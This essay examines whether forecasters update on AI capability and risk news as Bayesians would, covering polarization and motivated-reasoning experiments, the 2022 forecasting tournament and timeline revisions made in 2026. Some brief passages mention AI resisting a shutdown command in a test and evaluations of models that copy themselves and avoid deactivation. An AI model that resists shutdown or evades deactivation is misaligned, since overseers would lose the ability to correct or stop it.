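Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance and thinks a new system is equally likely to pass or fail its test. If a pass would raise her estimate to 30%, a failure must lower it to 10%. If she expected to be at 30% whatever happened, she would already have reason to say 30%. The requirement that her current estimate equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later is called the "martingale property". In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that people often violate it, because their beliefs change in ways they could have predicted.

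She can still think one direction is more likely. If she gave a pass only a 10% chance and it would raise her estimate to 65%, a failure would lower it to 15%. She would then be 90% sure that her estimate was about to fall, but the expected change would be zero because the unlikely rise would be much larger than the likely fall.

Tom's possible rise and fall don't cancel out. When he was at 50%, he should have thought the next system equally likely to pass or fail. A pass would take him to 67% and a failure to 20%, which average about 43%. If he understood his own habits, he could predict an average fall of nearly 7 points before seeing any result.

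The same reasoning limits how likely a person can think she is to change her mind by a lot. If she now puts the risk at 0.1%, let q be the chance she gives to later reaching 1%. Her estimate can't be below zero in the remaining cases, so q × 1% can't be more than 0.1%, and q can't be more than 10%. This limit holds even if her estimate might fall again afterwards, because when it reaches 1%, the average of her possible later estimates is also 1%. She can give the full 10% only if she expects her estimate to fall to zero otherwise. If she expects it to be 0.05% otherwise, q is only about 5%.

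In general, the chance that someone gives to ever reaching a higher estimate can be at most their current estimate divided by the higher one. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 50%. The same calculation limits a fall if it uses the chance of no catastrophe. If this person's risk estimate fell to 5%, that chance would rise from 75% to 95%, so they can give at most a 79% chance to falling that far.

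A survey could ask people how likely their estimate of AI risk is to reach a given level within five years. A skeptic now at 0.1% should give at most a 10% chance of reaching 1%. An answer of 30% would be incoherent, though perhaps only through carelessness. Actual revisions are harder to judge, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Even if a whole group of forecasters moves from 0.1% to 1%, its members may all be reacting to the same surprise.

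### Honest people who move unequally

Someone with no motive can change their estimates as Tom does. Suppose the news about each test comes from the company that built the system. Lena thinks the company always reports a real pass, but also claims a pass after two out of every seven failures. For her, a claimed pass is only twice as probable if AGI is coming as if it isn't, while an admitted failure is still a quarter as probable. If she starts at 50%, a claimed pass raises her estimate to 67% and an admitted failure then lowers it to 33%, the same changes as Tom's.

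Unlike Tom, Lena expects to hear more claims than admissions, about nine for every five. The extra claims make up for the lower weight she gives each one, so her estimate doesn't drift on average. But a researcher who saw her and Tom respond to only one claim and one admission couldn't tell them apart without asking how much each trusted the company, and Tom's answer might come from his fear.

People can also agree on the facts but disagree about what they imply. In a study by Scott Plous (1991), supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was unsafe. Jern, Chang and Kemp suggest in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that the supporters may have expected breakdowns at any plant and cared whether safety systems contained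 them, while the opponents may have thought that a safe plant wouldn't break down at all. News that an AI company had caught a dangerous flaw before releasing a model could divide people in the same way.

Jern and colleagues worked out when two Bayesians can move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. They can't if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, because they then share a likelihood ratio. But the evidence often also depends on a third factor about which they have different prior beliefs. Two spectators at a chess game may agree that white is winning but draw opposite conclusions about which player is better, because they disagree about who is playing white.

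In one example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. Bob is 80% sure of the opposite on both points. Both believe that 90% of studies find the truth when the experts are right, but only half do when the experts are wrong, because the experts' bias distorts the research. Alice and Bob then read two studies, one on each side. Such a split is more likely if the experts are wrong, and each thinks the experts are probably on the other side, so both become more confident in their own view. Alice goes from 80% to 88% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Bob goes from 20% to 12%.

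Alice and Bob can't both be right about what most experts think, but neither has reasoned badly. Similarly, AI skeptics often think that hype dominates the field, while worried people often think that companies play down the danger, so a year of mixed news could leave both sides more confident.

Jern and colleagues also simulated people with randomly chosen beliefs, and opinions moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of cases when a third factor could affect the evidence independently of the hypothesis. The researchers then gave 417 people a medical puzzle with two contradictory test results. In one version, the background information made it rational to become more certain of the first diagnosis. When told that the two tests couldn't both be right, 43% of the people given this version became more certain, compared with 22% in a control version. Many people therefore didn't follow Bayes' rule,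 but background beliefs did affect answers in the predicted direction.

*Rational Polarization*, a philosophical defense of people who polarize, accepts that background beliefs can't make *predictable* polarization rational on the standard Bayesian account. If Alice knew in advance that she would read one study on each side and end up at 88%, she should have been at 88% already. The paper therefore rejects some of the standard assumptions. Someone who keeps those assumptions should be suspicious if they can predict that a year of reading about AI will make them more confident in their present view, whatever happens that year.

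### Prior beliefs that look like motives

Most experiments on political motivated reasoning use one of two designs. In one, all participants read the same description of a study's methods, but half learn that the study reached a conclusion their side would like and half learn that it reached the opposite conclusion. In the other, all participants read the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it. If people rate the study or the information more highly when it suits their side, researchers often infer a political motive.

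*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that we often can't infer a motive from unequal responses to evidence, because changing the conclusion or who endorses it also changes things besides the motive. People usually already believe the conclusions that suit them politically, and they may have good reasons to trust their own party more.

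Prior belief can strongly affect how a reader rates studies, even without any motive. Suppose a reader thinks that 80% of studies are sound and always reach the right answer, and that the other 20% are worthless and reach either answer equally often. The reader is also 95% sure that current AI can't do original research. If a study finds that AI can't, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the study is sound at 88%. If a study with identical methods finds that AI can, the chance is only 29%. Even if this reader hoped that AI could do research, they would still have to rate the second study much lower.

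The enzyme and caffeine experiments in the third section have some version of this problem, though Kunda tried to reduce it. A convincing experiment has to compare people who have different wishes but the same prior beliefs and the same trust in the source.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The best-known experiment on unequal responses to evidence doesn't meet this standard. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 24 strong supporters and 24 strong opponents of the death penalty. All 48 read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't, along with criticisms and replies. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as 3.1 points better conducted than the other, on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated the anti-deterrence study 1.8 points higher. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points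 further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that it can be reasonable to doubt a study because it contradicts what you already know. They objected when people then used the studies to strengthen the belief that had caused the doubt. The example of Alice and Bob shows that even this can be rational, though Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students reasoned that way.

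The students' views may not have moved apart at all. Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on the students' own reports of how much they had changed, which may be inaccurate, and had no control group. Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the original procedure with 118 people in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and found the same pattern in self-reported change. But when they randomly assigned people to read different combinations of studies, both sides moved, if at all, in the direction of the evidence. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, reading two pro-deterrence studies instead of two anti-deterrence ones would move supporters about 0.68 points toward the death penalty and opponents about 0.23 points in the same direction. The separate effects on opponents were too small to distinguish from zero.

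Guess and Coppock found no backlash in two other experiments, including one on gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. An earlier follow-up to the Stanford study, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often. In *Confronting core issues*, researchers used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions, and opinions hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Such vitriol may be more common in arguments about AI on social media than in psychology experiments.

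These results count against the idea that facts regularly backfire, but they don't rule out asymmetric updating. Tom moved in the right direction after every test and still went from 50% to 11%. A researcher can detect someone like him only by knowing how far he should have moved.

### News about oneself

Some economists solve this problem by giving people evidence of known strength on a subject they care about. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), David Eil and Justin Rao had people take an intelligence test or be rated by others for their looks. Participants estimated their rank in a group of ten, then revised the estimate three times, each time after learning whether they ranked above or below another randomly chosen member. They followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but responded to bad news more weakly and less consistently.

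Markus Möbius and colleagues used an even simpler signal in *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022). They gave 656 students an intelligence quiz and asked them how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Each student then received four messages about whether they had, each with a 75% chance of being correct. A positive message has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a negative message has a ratio of 1/3, so one of each should leave a student's estimate unchanged. The students adjusted their estimates much less than Bayes' rule requires, and about 15% more for good news than for bad.

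In the model, this means w was low for all evidence and slightly lower for unwelcome evidence. Everyone knew how reliable the messages were, so differences in trust probably don't explain the gap. But *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) lists three experiments of this general type in which people responded more to good news and five that found no evidence of this asymmetry. General conservatism is so strong in these experiments that a small asymmetry is hard to detect.

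Psychologists found a larger asymmetry with more natural information, but a problem with the measurement may explain it. In *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality* (2011), Tali Sharot and colleagues asked 19 people to estimate their chances of experiencing 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. The participants then saw the average person's risk and estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own, which counted as good news, than when it was higher.

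Punit Shah and colleagues argued in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016) that this method can misclassify news. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of a disease is 30% and puts her own at 20% because she is unusually fit. If she learns that the average is 25%, this counts as bad news under the method because it is higher than her 20%. But the disease is less common than she thought, so she should lower her estimate. If she does, her response is wrongly classified as ignoring bad news.

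Shah and colleagues showed with simulations that perfectly rational people could seem optimistic under this method, partly because it can misclassify news and partly because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. They also ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with further tests in which the asymmetry remained. The dispute is relevant to AI because forecasters also have private reasons for their estimates. For example, a skeptic who had assumed a figure of 10% would be right to feel reassured on hearing that the average expert puts the risk at 5%.

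### A message that should teach nothing

Thaler's own design avoids most of these problems by using evidence that a Bayesian would ignore. In June 2018, about 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and racial discrimination. In one question, they were given the murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and had to estimate the rate in 2016. Participants gave their median, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

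Each participant then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a randomly chosen source, either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which source had sent it, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

Someone who has given their real median thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely to be true. From their point of view, True News and Fake News were therefore each equally likely to send either message. The likelihood ratio for the source is 1 whichever message they see, so their estimate of the chance that it came from True News shouldn't depend on what it says. This holds whether they think the murder rate doubled or halved, because each message refers to their own median. Participants also had no reason to trust one side's source more, since the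 same two sources sent both kinds of message.

Even so, participants thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true when it favored the party they preferred. The gap was larger for stronger partisans, and it appeared on eight of the nine political topics. Participants trusted messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, more than unwelcome political messages but less than welcome ones. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

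Different values of w can't explain this result. A likelihood ratio of 1 is still 1 when raised to any power, so a person who only gave too little weight to unwelcome evidence would have treated both messages alike. Thaler's model instead adds a separate term for motive:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × (strength of motive)

Here φ (phi) is a person's susceptibility to motivated reasoning, and a Bayesian has a φ of zero. The motive acts like an extra piece of evidence. Based on the average answers, the difference between a welcome and an unwelcome message had about the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.45. The effect is real, but moving someone as far as Tom would take many such messages.

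The design depends on people reporting their true medians. A Republican who answered the murder question hastily might think harder when the message appeared, realize their answer was below their true median, and reasonably trust a message saying "higher". Thaler found no sign that people spent longer on messages they wanted to hear, but couldn't completely rule out this explanation. He also had to assume what each party's supporters wanted to be true.

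### Recent tests and reviews

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) wanted a test that works with ordinary political information. They used the fact that a Bayesian's final belief doesn't depend on the order of the evidence, since multiplying likelihood ratios in any order gives the same result. But if a piece of information creates a motive, it can bias how people read later information.

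In the first experiment, participants read arguments about real ballot propositions and learned, either before or after the arguments, which party's members supported each proposition. These endorsements had a large effect, but it was no larger when people saw them first. In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

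Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics may be less common than people think, and may arise mainly when people are arguing. This is hard to reconcile with Thaler's results, because his participants weren't arguing with anyone. Perhaps an endorsement of an obscure proposition creates only a weak motive, while a question about Obama's record on crime creates a strong one. If arguing matters most, public critics and advocates in the AI debate would be more prone to motivated reasoning than survey respondents.

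Other recent work suggests caution about calling one side rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) was a joint project by psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or everyone resists evidence. They first tested political statements and sources on about 2,000 people to find balanced pairs of claims, and sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. In two further studies with 6,181 people, conservatives changed their beliefs less in response to evidence than liberals did, but only by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People with more extreme views were also slightly more rigid in most comparisons.

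In their review *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) are more confident that partisans systematically favor their own side when choosing what information to seek out and believe. This favoritism may well be robust, but many of the experiments used as evidence for it have the problem that Tappin and colleagues describe.

Greater intelligence may not protect people from motivated reasoning. In *Bayesian or biased?*, people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer on political questions. But *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that higher cognitive ability made motivated reasoning worse on some topics, even though it helped people judge the news overall. It also found more motivated reasoning on complex subjects than on simple ones. AGI is a complex subject, so this is a reason to expect some motivated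 reasoning in forecasts of it.

### Adapting the designs to news about AI

Thaler's design is the best of these for separating motive from prior belief, and researchers could adapt it to AI capabilities. They would need facts about AI that they know and the participants don't, such as how many of 500 research problems an AI system solved in an unpublished test. Each participant would give a median estimate, see a message saying the true number was higher or lower, and then judge the chance that the message was true. A point system with a cash prize, like Thaler's, would reward accurate answers.

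Someone like Marta might guess that the system solved 50 problems, and a worried expert might guess 300. If both are coherent and give their real medians, they should trust "higher" and "lower" equally. We would expect Tom to trust "lower" more, and a person who finds an AI apocalypse exciting, or who has staked a career on early AGI, to trust "higher" more. The same experiment would therefore test for motivated reasoning in both directions.

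A skeptic who trusts the message "lower" more readily than "higher" might want AI to be safe, but might also want to have been right. Researchers could separate these motives by asking about both dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and fairly harmless ones, such as translating poetry. A skeptic who is afraid should show a larger gap between responses to the two messages on the dangerous abilities, while one who is proud of their forecasts should show a similar gap on both kinds. Before showing any message, researchers would also have to check each participant's median by asking whether they would rather bet on "higher" or "lower". Anyone with a preference would need to adjust their number until they had none.

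Little and Nunnari's approach could be used with more realistic news. Everyone would read the same detailed account of a new AI system's performance. Some would learn before reading it, and others afterward, that the ability it describes would make it easier for AI to escape human control. Coherent readers should make the same capability forecast in either order. If those who learned about the danger first gave lower forecasts, they probably read the account more skeptically, though order can also affect what people remember.

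Even the adapted version of Thaler's experiment could show only that a group was biased about facts that researchers can check. It couldn't measure how far the bias had moved anyone's forecast for 2050, and it would be a poor way to diagnose bias in an individual. Given how much answers varied in Thaler's data, Tom would have to answer about 140 questions before a gap of 9 points could be clearly distinguished from noise.

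## How risk estimates moved as AI advanced

AI improved faster between 2022 and 2026 than most forecasters expected, which gave many people a reason to raise their capability forecasts. If their low risk estimates depended on those forecasts, the estimates should have gone up too. If Marta, the careful forecaster, raises her probability of AGI from 10% to 60% and still thinks AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, her overall risk estimate rises from 1% to 6%. If Sam, who thinks AGI would be almost harmless, makes the same change to his capability forecast, his risk estimate rises from 0.05% to 0.3%.

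Tom doesn't want to believe in the danger. If he admits that AGI is now 60% likely but still puts the overall risk at 1%, his estimate of the risk if AGI is built must have fallen from 10% to less than 2%. He might have learned something that makes AGI look safer. Otherwise, he seems to have replaced one reason for dismissing the danger with another.

### The tournament of 2022

The best record of what people thought before the recent progress in AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts who made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams for part of the time, and the organizers gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

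Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so for questions about the years after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted the answers of other superforecasters and experts, and scored more points the closer they came. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, notes that people who did well at this tended to give lower risk estimates. That may mean they had better judgment, or only that superforecasters are a small group who know one another's opinions.

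The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Extinction here meant reducing the population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters also estimated the risk of human extinction assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. This is the fourfold rise mentioned earlier, but it may partly reflect a difference between the questions. The follow-up question asked about extinction without saying that AI had to cause it, and the superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. So 1% is probably close to the highest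 extinction risk that these forecasters attributed to AGI this century.

### How wrong the forecasts were

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI's results on well-known tests. Each group gave the following probabilities to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
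|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these outcomes a probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters had expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. As usual, the group with the lower capability forecasts also had the lower risk estimates, and this time its capability forecasts were further from the truth.

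The underestimates continued after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic about progress, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, some readers accused him of believing the companies' hype, but he also underestimated progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had scored 94% by September.

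Todd had little motive to dismiss AI. He attributes his underestimates to not knowing in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Superforecasters may have made a more cautious version of the same mistake, so their underestimates alone aren't evidence of motivated reasoning.

The tournament's climate questions give a better clue to why the superforecasters were cautious. Both groups overestimated the progress of green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their predictions for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

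Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did in both AI and green technology, which left their forecasts further off than the experts' on AI but closer on climate. This fits a general belief that technology changes slowly, which can lower both capability forecasts and risk estimates without motivated reasoning. If superforecasters had simply been more prone to wishful thinking than experts, we would expect them to have been more hopeful about technology that could limit climate change. However, this evidence comes from only a handful of questions, and the climate experts and AI experts were different people.

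The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk, and none of the correlations were statistically significant. But the accuracy scores combined all 38 questions, including ones on nuclear weapons and carbon capture, so these results don't show whether being wrong about AI was related to low risk estimates. Many of the questions were about things that rarely happen or change slowly, and a formula that always predicted no change did better than the typical forecaster. Someone who expected little to happen could score well overall while being badly wrong about AI. A more useful analysis would compare each person's errors on the AI questions alone with their estimate of AI risk.

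### How much the risk estimates should have risen

A coherent person who underestimated AI progress need not now have a high risk estimate. Suppose Ruth, a superforecaster, thought in 2022 that AI had a 20% chance of being on a fast path and an 80% chance of being on a slow one. She gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2070 on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow one, or 22% overall. She gave AI a 10% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 on the fast path and a 0.4% chance on the slow one, or about 2.3% overall, the same as the superforecasters' median.

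When AI wins the medal, her confidence in the fast path rises under Bayes' rule from 20% to 86%, and her forecast of AGI by 2070 rises from 22% to 62%. If she thinks AGI would bring a 1% chance of extinction and the risk is negligible without it, her overall risk estimate rises from 0.22% to 0.62%, which is still below 1% despite the large change in her view of AI's progress.

She could reasonably change her estimate by less than this if she thought mathematical skill was weak evidence about AGI. But it would be odd not to change it at all. If she puts AGI at 62% and keeps the overall risk at 0.22%, her estimate of the risk given AGI has fallen from 1% to about 0.36%, and she would have to explain why.

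Superforecasters seem to have become more confident that AGI will arrive. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave 9%. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median year for this, if it happened, was 2047. The two sets of forecasts came from different people and used different definitions, so they don't show how far any one person moved.

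### Asking the same people again

The obvious test would be to ask the tournament's participants for their risk estimates again. The closest that LEAP has come is a repeated question about AI's impact. In the summer of 2025 panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again, the first time it had repeated one, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

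Over nine months, the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, closing about half the gap. We would expect this if the superforecasters had started with lower expectations and the same news had surprised them more. It also counts against the idea that superforecasters, as a group, refuse to learn from AI progress.

Individual forecasts moved in both directions. While 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. No obvious event in those nine months explains why AI would seem so much less important to that 11%. Many people probably don't have a settled view and give a somewhat different answer each time, which would make it hard to detect a small bias in how any individual responds to news.

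A higher level on Silver's scale isn't a higher risk estimate, either. An AI that ended humanity would surely count as level 10, but one that cured most diseases might too.

The closest thing to a repeated question about risk is in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where skeptics and concerned participants gave estimates about two months apart. GPT-4 had just come out. Five of the eleven skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting a sixth whose increase only corrected a typing error. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that three of those six had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. One had gone from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Two months is too short to test how people respond to years of progress, but the results show that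 worried people can lower their risk estimates in response to good news even when AI is advancing quickly.

Comparing different groups at different times can give the wrong answer about how risk estimates changed. The tournament's AI experts put the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. In 2026 the median LEAP expert put it at 10%, even assuming rapid progress. The lower figure may not mean that experts became less worried as AI became more capable, because the tournament's experts may have been a more worried group from the start. Only about 30 AI experts answered in the tournament, compared with more than 300 on LEAP.

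The large surveys of AI researchers have the same weakness. AI Impacts, the group that runs them, reported that the expected time until human-level AI fell by one to five decades between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. The question about outcomes assumes that human-level AI will exist, so earlier dates alone gave people little reason to change their answers. The unchanged median therefore doesn't show that they refused to connect capability with danger. The 2023 survey also had about four times as many participants, from six publication venues instead of two.

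Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That suggests widespread concern, but we can't tell whether AI progress caused it without earlier answers from the same researchers.

A proper test may come in 2030, if the tournament's superforecasters are surveyed again that year. One question in the 2023 collaboration was whether their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 would then be 5% or more. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance. If the institute asks them again, it should also repeat the question about AGI by 2070, this time specifying that AI must be the cause of the extinction.

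### What the skeptics of 2023 said would change their minds

We can already compare some events with what the skeptics said in 2023. One question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving one of the problems still open on David Hilbert's 1900 list, a Millennium Prize problem (each carries a $1 million reward), or the Collatz conjecture. For a solution to count, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers had to judge that people had found its key pieces by prompting an AI system.

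AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, according to Todd, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct and the panel decides that the AI's contribution was the key one, the forecast event has happened. The news surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a result like this was about 2054, and Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The skeptics had thought it more likely than the concerned group did, giving it a median chance of 20% by 2030, compared with 10%.

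The median skeptic had put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% if such a result occurred and an implied 0.10% if it didn't. A skeptic who still says 0.12% today is therefore consistent with the group's earlier forecast. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved one of these problems and an implied 23.75% if it didn't, so the result gives its members little reason for more alarm either.

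The answer to the question about autonomous replication is yes only if METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project concludes by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire the resources they need, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The tests must take place in real conditions or a close simulation. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

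Under this forecast, the median skeptic should go to 1% if an evaluator reports all three abilities. Evidence that a model can break into computer networks, or that it resisted a shutdown command in one artificial test, wouldn't be enough. Until an evaluator reports all three, a skeptic who stays at 0.1% is still consistent with the forecast. The 1% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the skeptics' median was 0.25% when they spent only about ten minutes on a slightly different version of the question.

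Participants considered 37 possible events, and the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise to 0.5% or higher for only six of them. These were the finding about replication, two escalating disasters caused by AI, an AI swinging an election on its own initiative, explosive economic growth, a forecast that technology capable of causing extinction would almost certainly exist by 2100, and a change of mind among superforecasters. Events that mainly showed AI's ability would have little effect. If AI could write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, assemble a complicated model car or forecast better than a team of superforecasters, the median skeptic's risk estimate would be at most 0.20%.

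AI progress since 2023 is a weak test of the skeptics because most of them had said beforehand that they were waiting for evidence of danger, and better test scores aren't evidence of danger. Their earlier statements make their steady estimates coherent but don't prove that their reasoning was unbiased, since people can also protect a conclusion by deciding early that most of the evidence they are likely to see won't count.

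### Forecasters who changed their minds in public

Several forecasters moved their dates for very advanced AI much earlier in 2026. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has published the most detailed record of how its forecasts changed.

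In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One reason for the change was new data showing that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than he had thought. He also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of one person's work to one year, because a new model had impressed him.

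The data would probably have moved anyone's forecast in the same direction. Lowering the requirement was more of a personal judgment, and someone who expects AGI soon would find it easier to talk themselves into it. A forecaster might also count the same evidence twice by treating an impressive model as a reason both to project a faster trend and to lower the requirement.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened timelines only slightly. The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), shortened them much more. All its forecasters thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Previously, the earliest forecast had been Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of such AI before 2029. The main reason for the change was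 METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

All three updates went in the same direction. A coherent forecaster's revisions should cancel out on average, but this is only weak evidence of a problem, since three coin tosses all come up the same a quarter of the time. The small change in August also suggests that the group doesn't make large changes to its dates every time it reviews them.

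The November update gives probabilities for dates but not for catastrophe, so we can't tell how far Lifland and colleagues' risk estimates moved. They call for an industry-wide pause and think companies are not on track to solve alignment. For someone who was already almost certain that AGI would arrive this century, an earlier date barely changes the probability that it arrives, and so adds very little risk by itself. Their risk estimate could still rise substantially if they thought early AGI was more dangerous because people would have less time to prepare. If each update included a probability of catastrophe, we could see how much of their alarm comes from the new dates.

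In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Expecting AGI sooner should raise anyone's estimate of near-term risk, even if their estimate for the whole century stays the same. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

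Another of the 2023 questions was whether at least three of five named researchers, including Christiano and Nanda, would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. The concerned group said that this would lower their median estimate to 6%, the largest effect of any short-term question for them apart from a solution to the alignment problem. If neither Christiano nor Nanda has halved his estimate, the other three would all have to do so. The median skeptic's estimate wouldn't have changed, and both groups were planning to follow people who already agreed with them.

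### New reasons for an old conclusion

When someone's risk estimate stays low after AI has beaten their forecasts, it helps to know what they said before. In July 2025, according to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted something close to the recent progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about that, so his capability forecast ought to rise. His fear of a catastrophe on the scale of COVID doesn't depend on AGI and needn't change much. But he also thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. He should be more worried now if he thinks so because current AI is unreliable, but better mathematics makes less difference if his reason is that humanity would be very hard to wipe out.

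Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who expects little from language models, has a separate reason for thinking AI risk is low. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that AI would have such a desire only if people built it in. This argument may be wrong, but he was making it years before the recent results, so he didn't invent it to replace a failed capability forecast.

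The same is true of Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case for low risk in April 2025 already relied on human control rather than on AI staying weak. But they later said they were more likely to be completely wrong if AI became able to improve itself. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research should make them less confident, though faster research doesn't show that companies have lost control of it.

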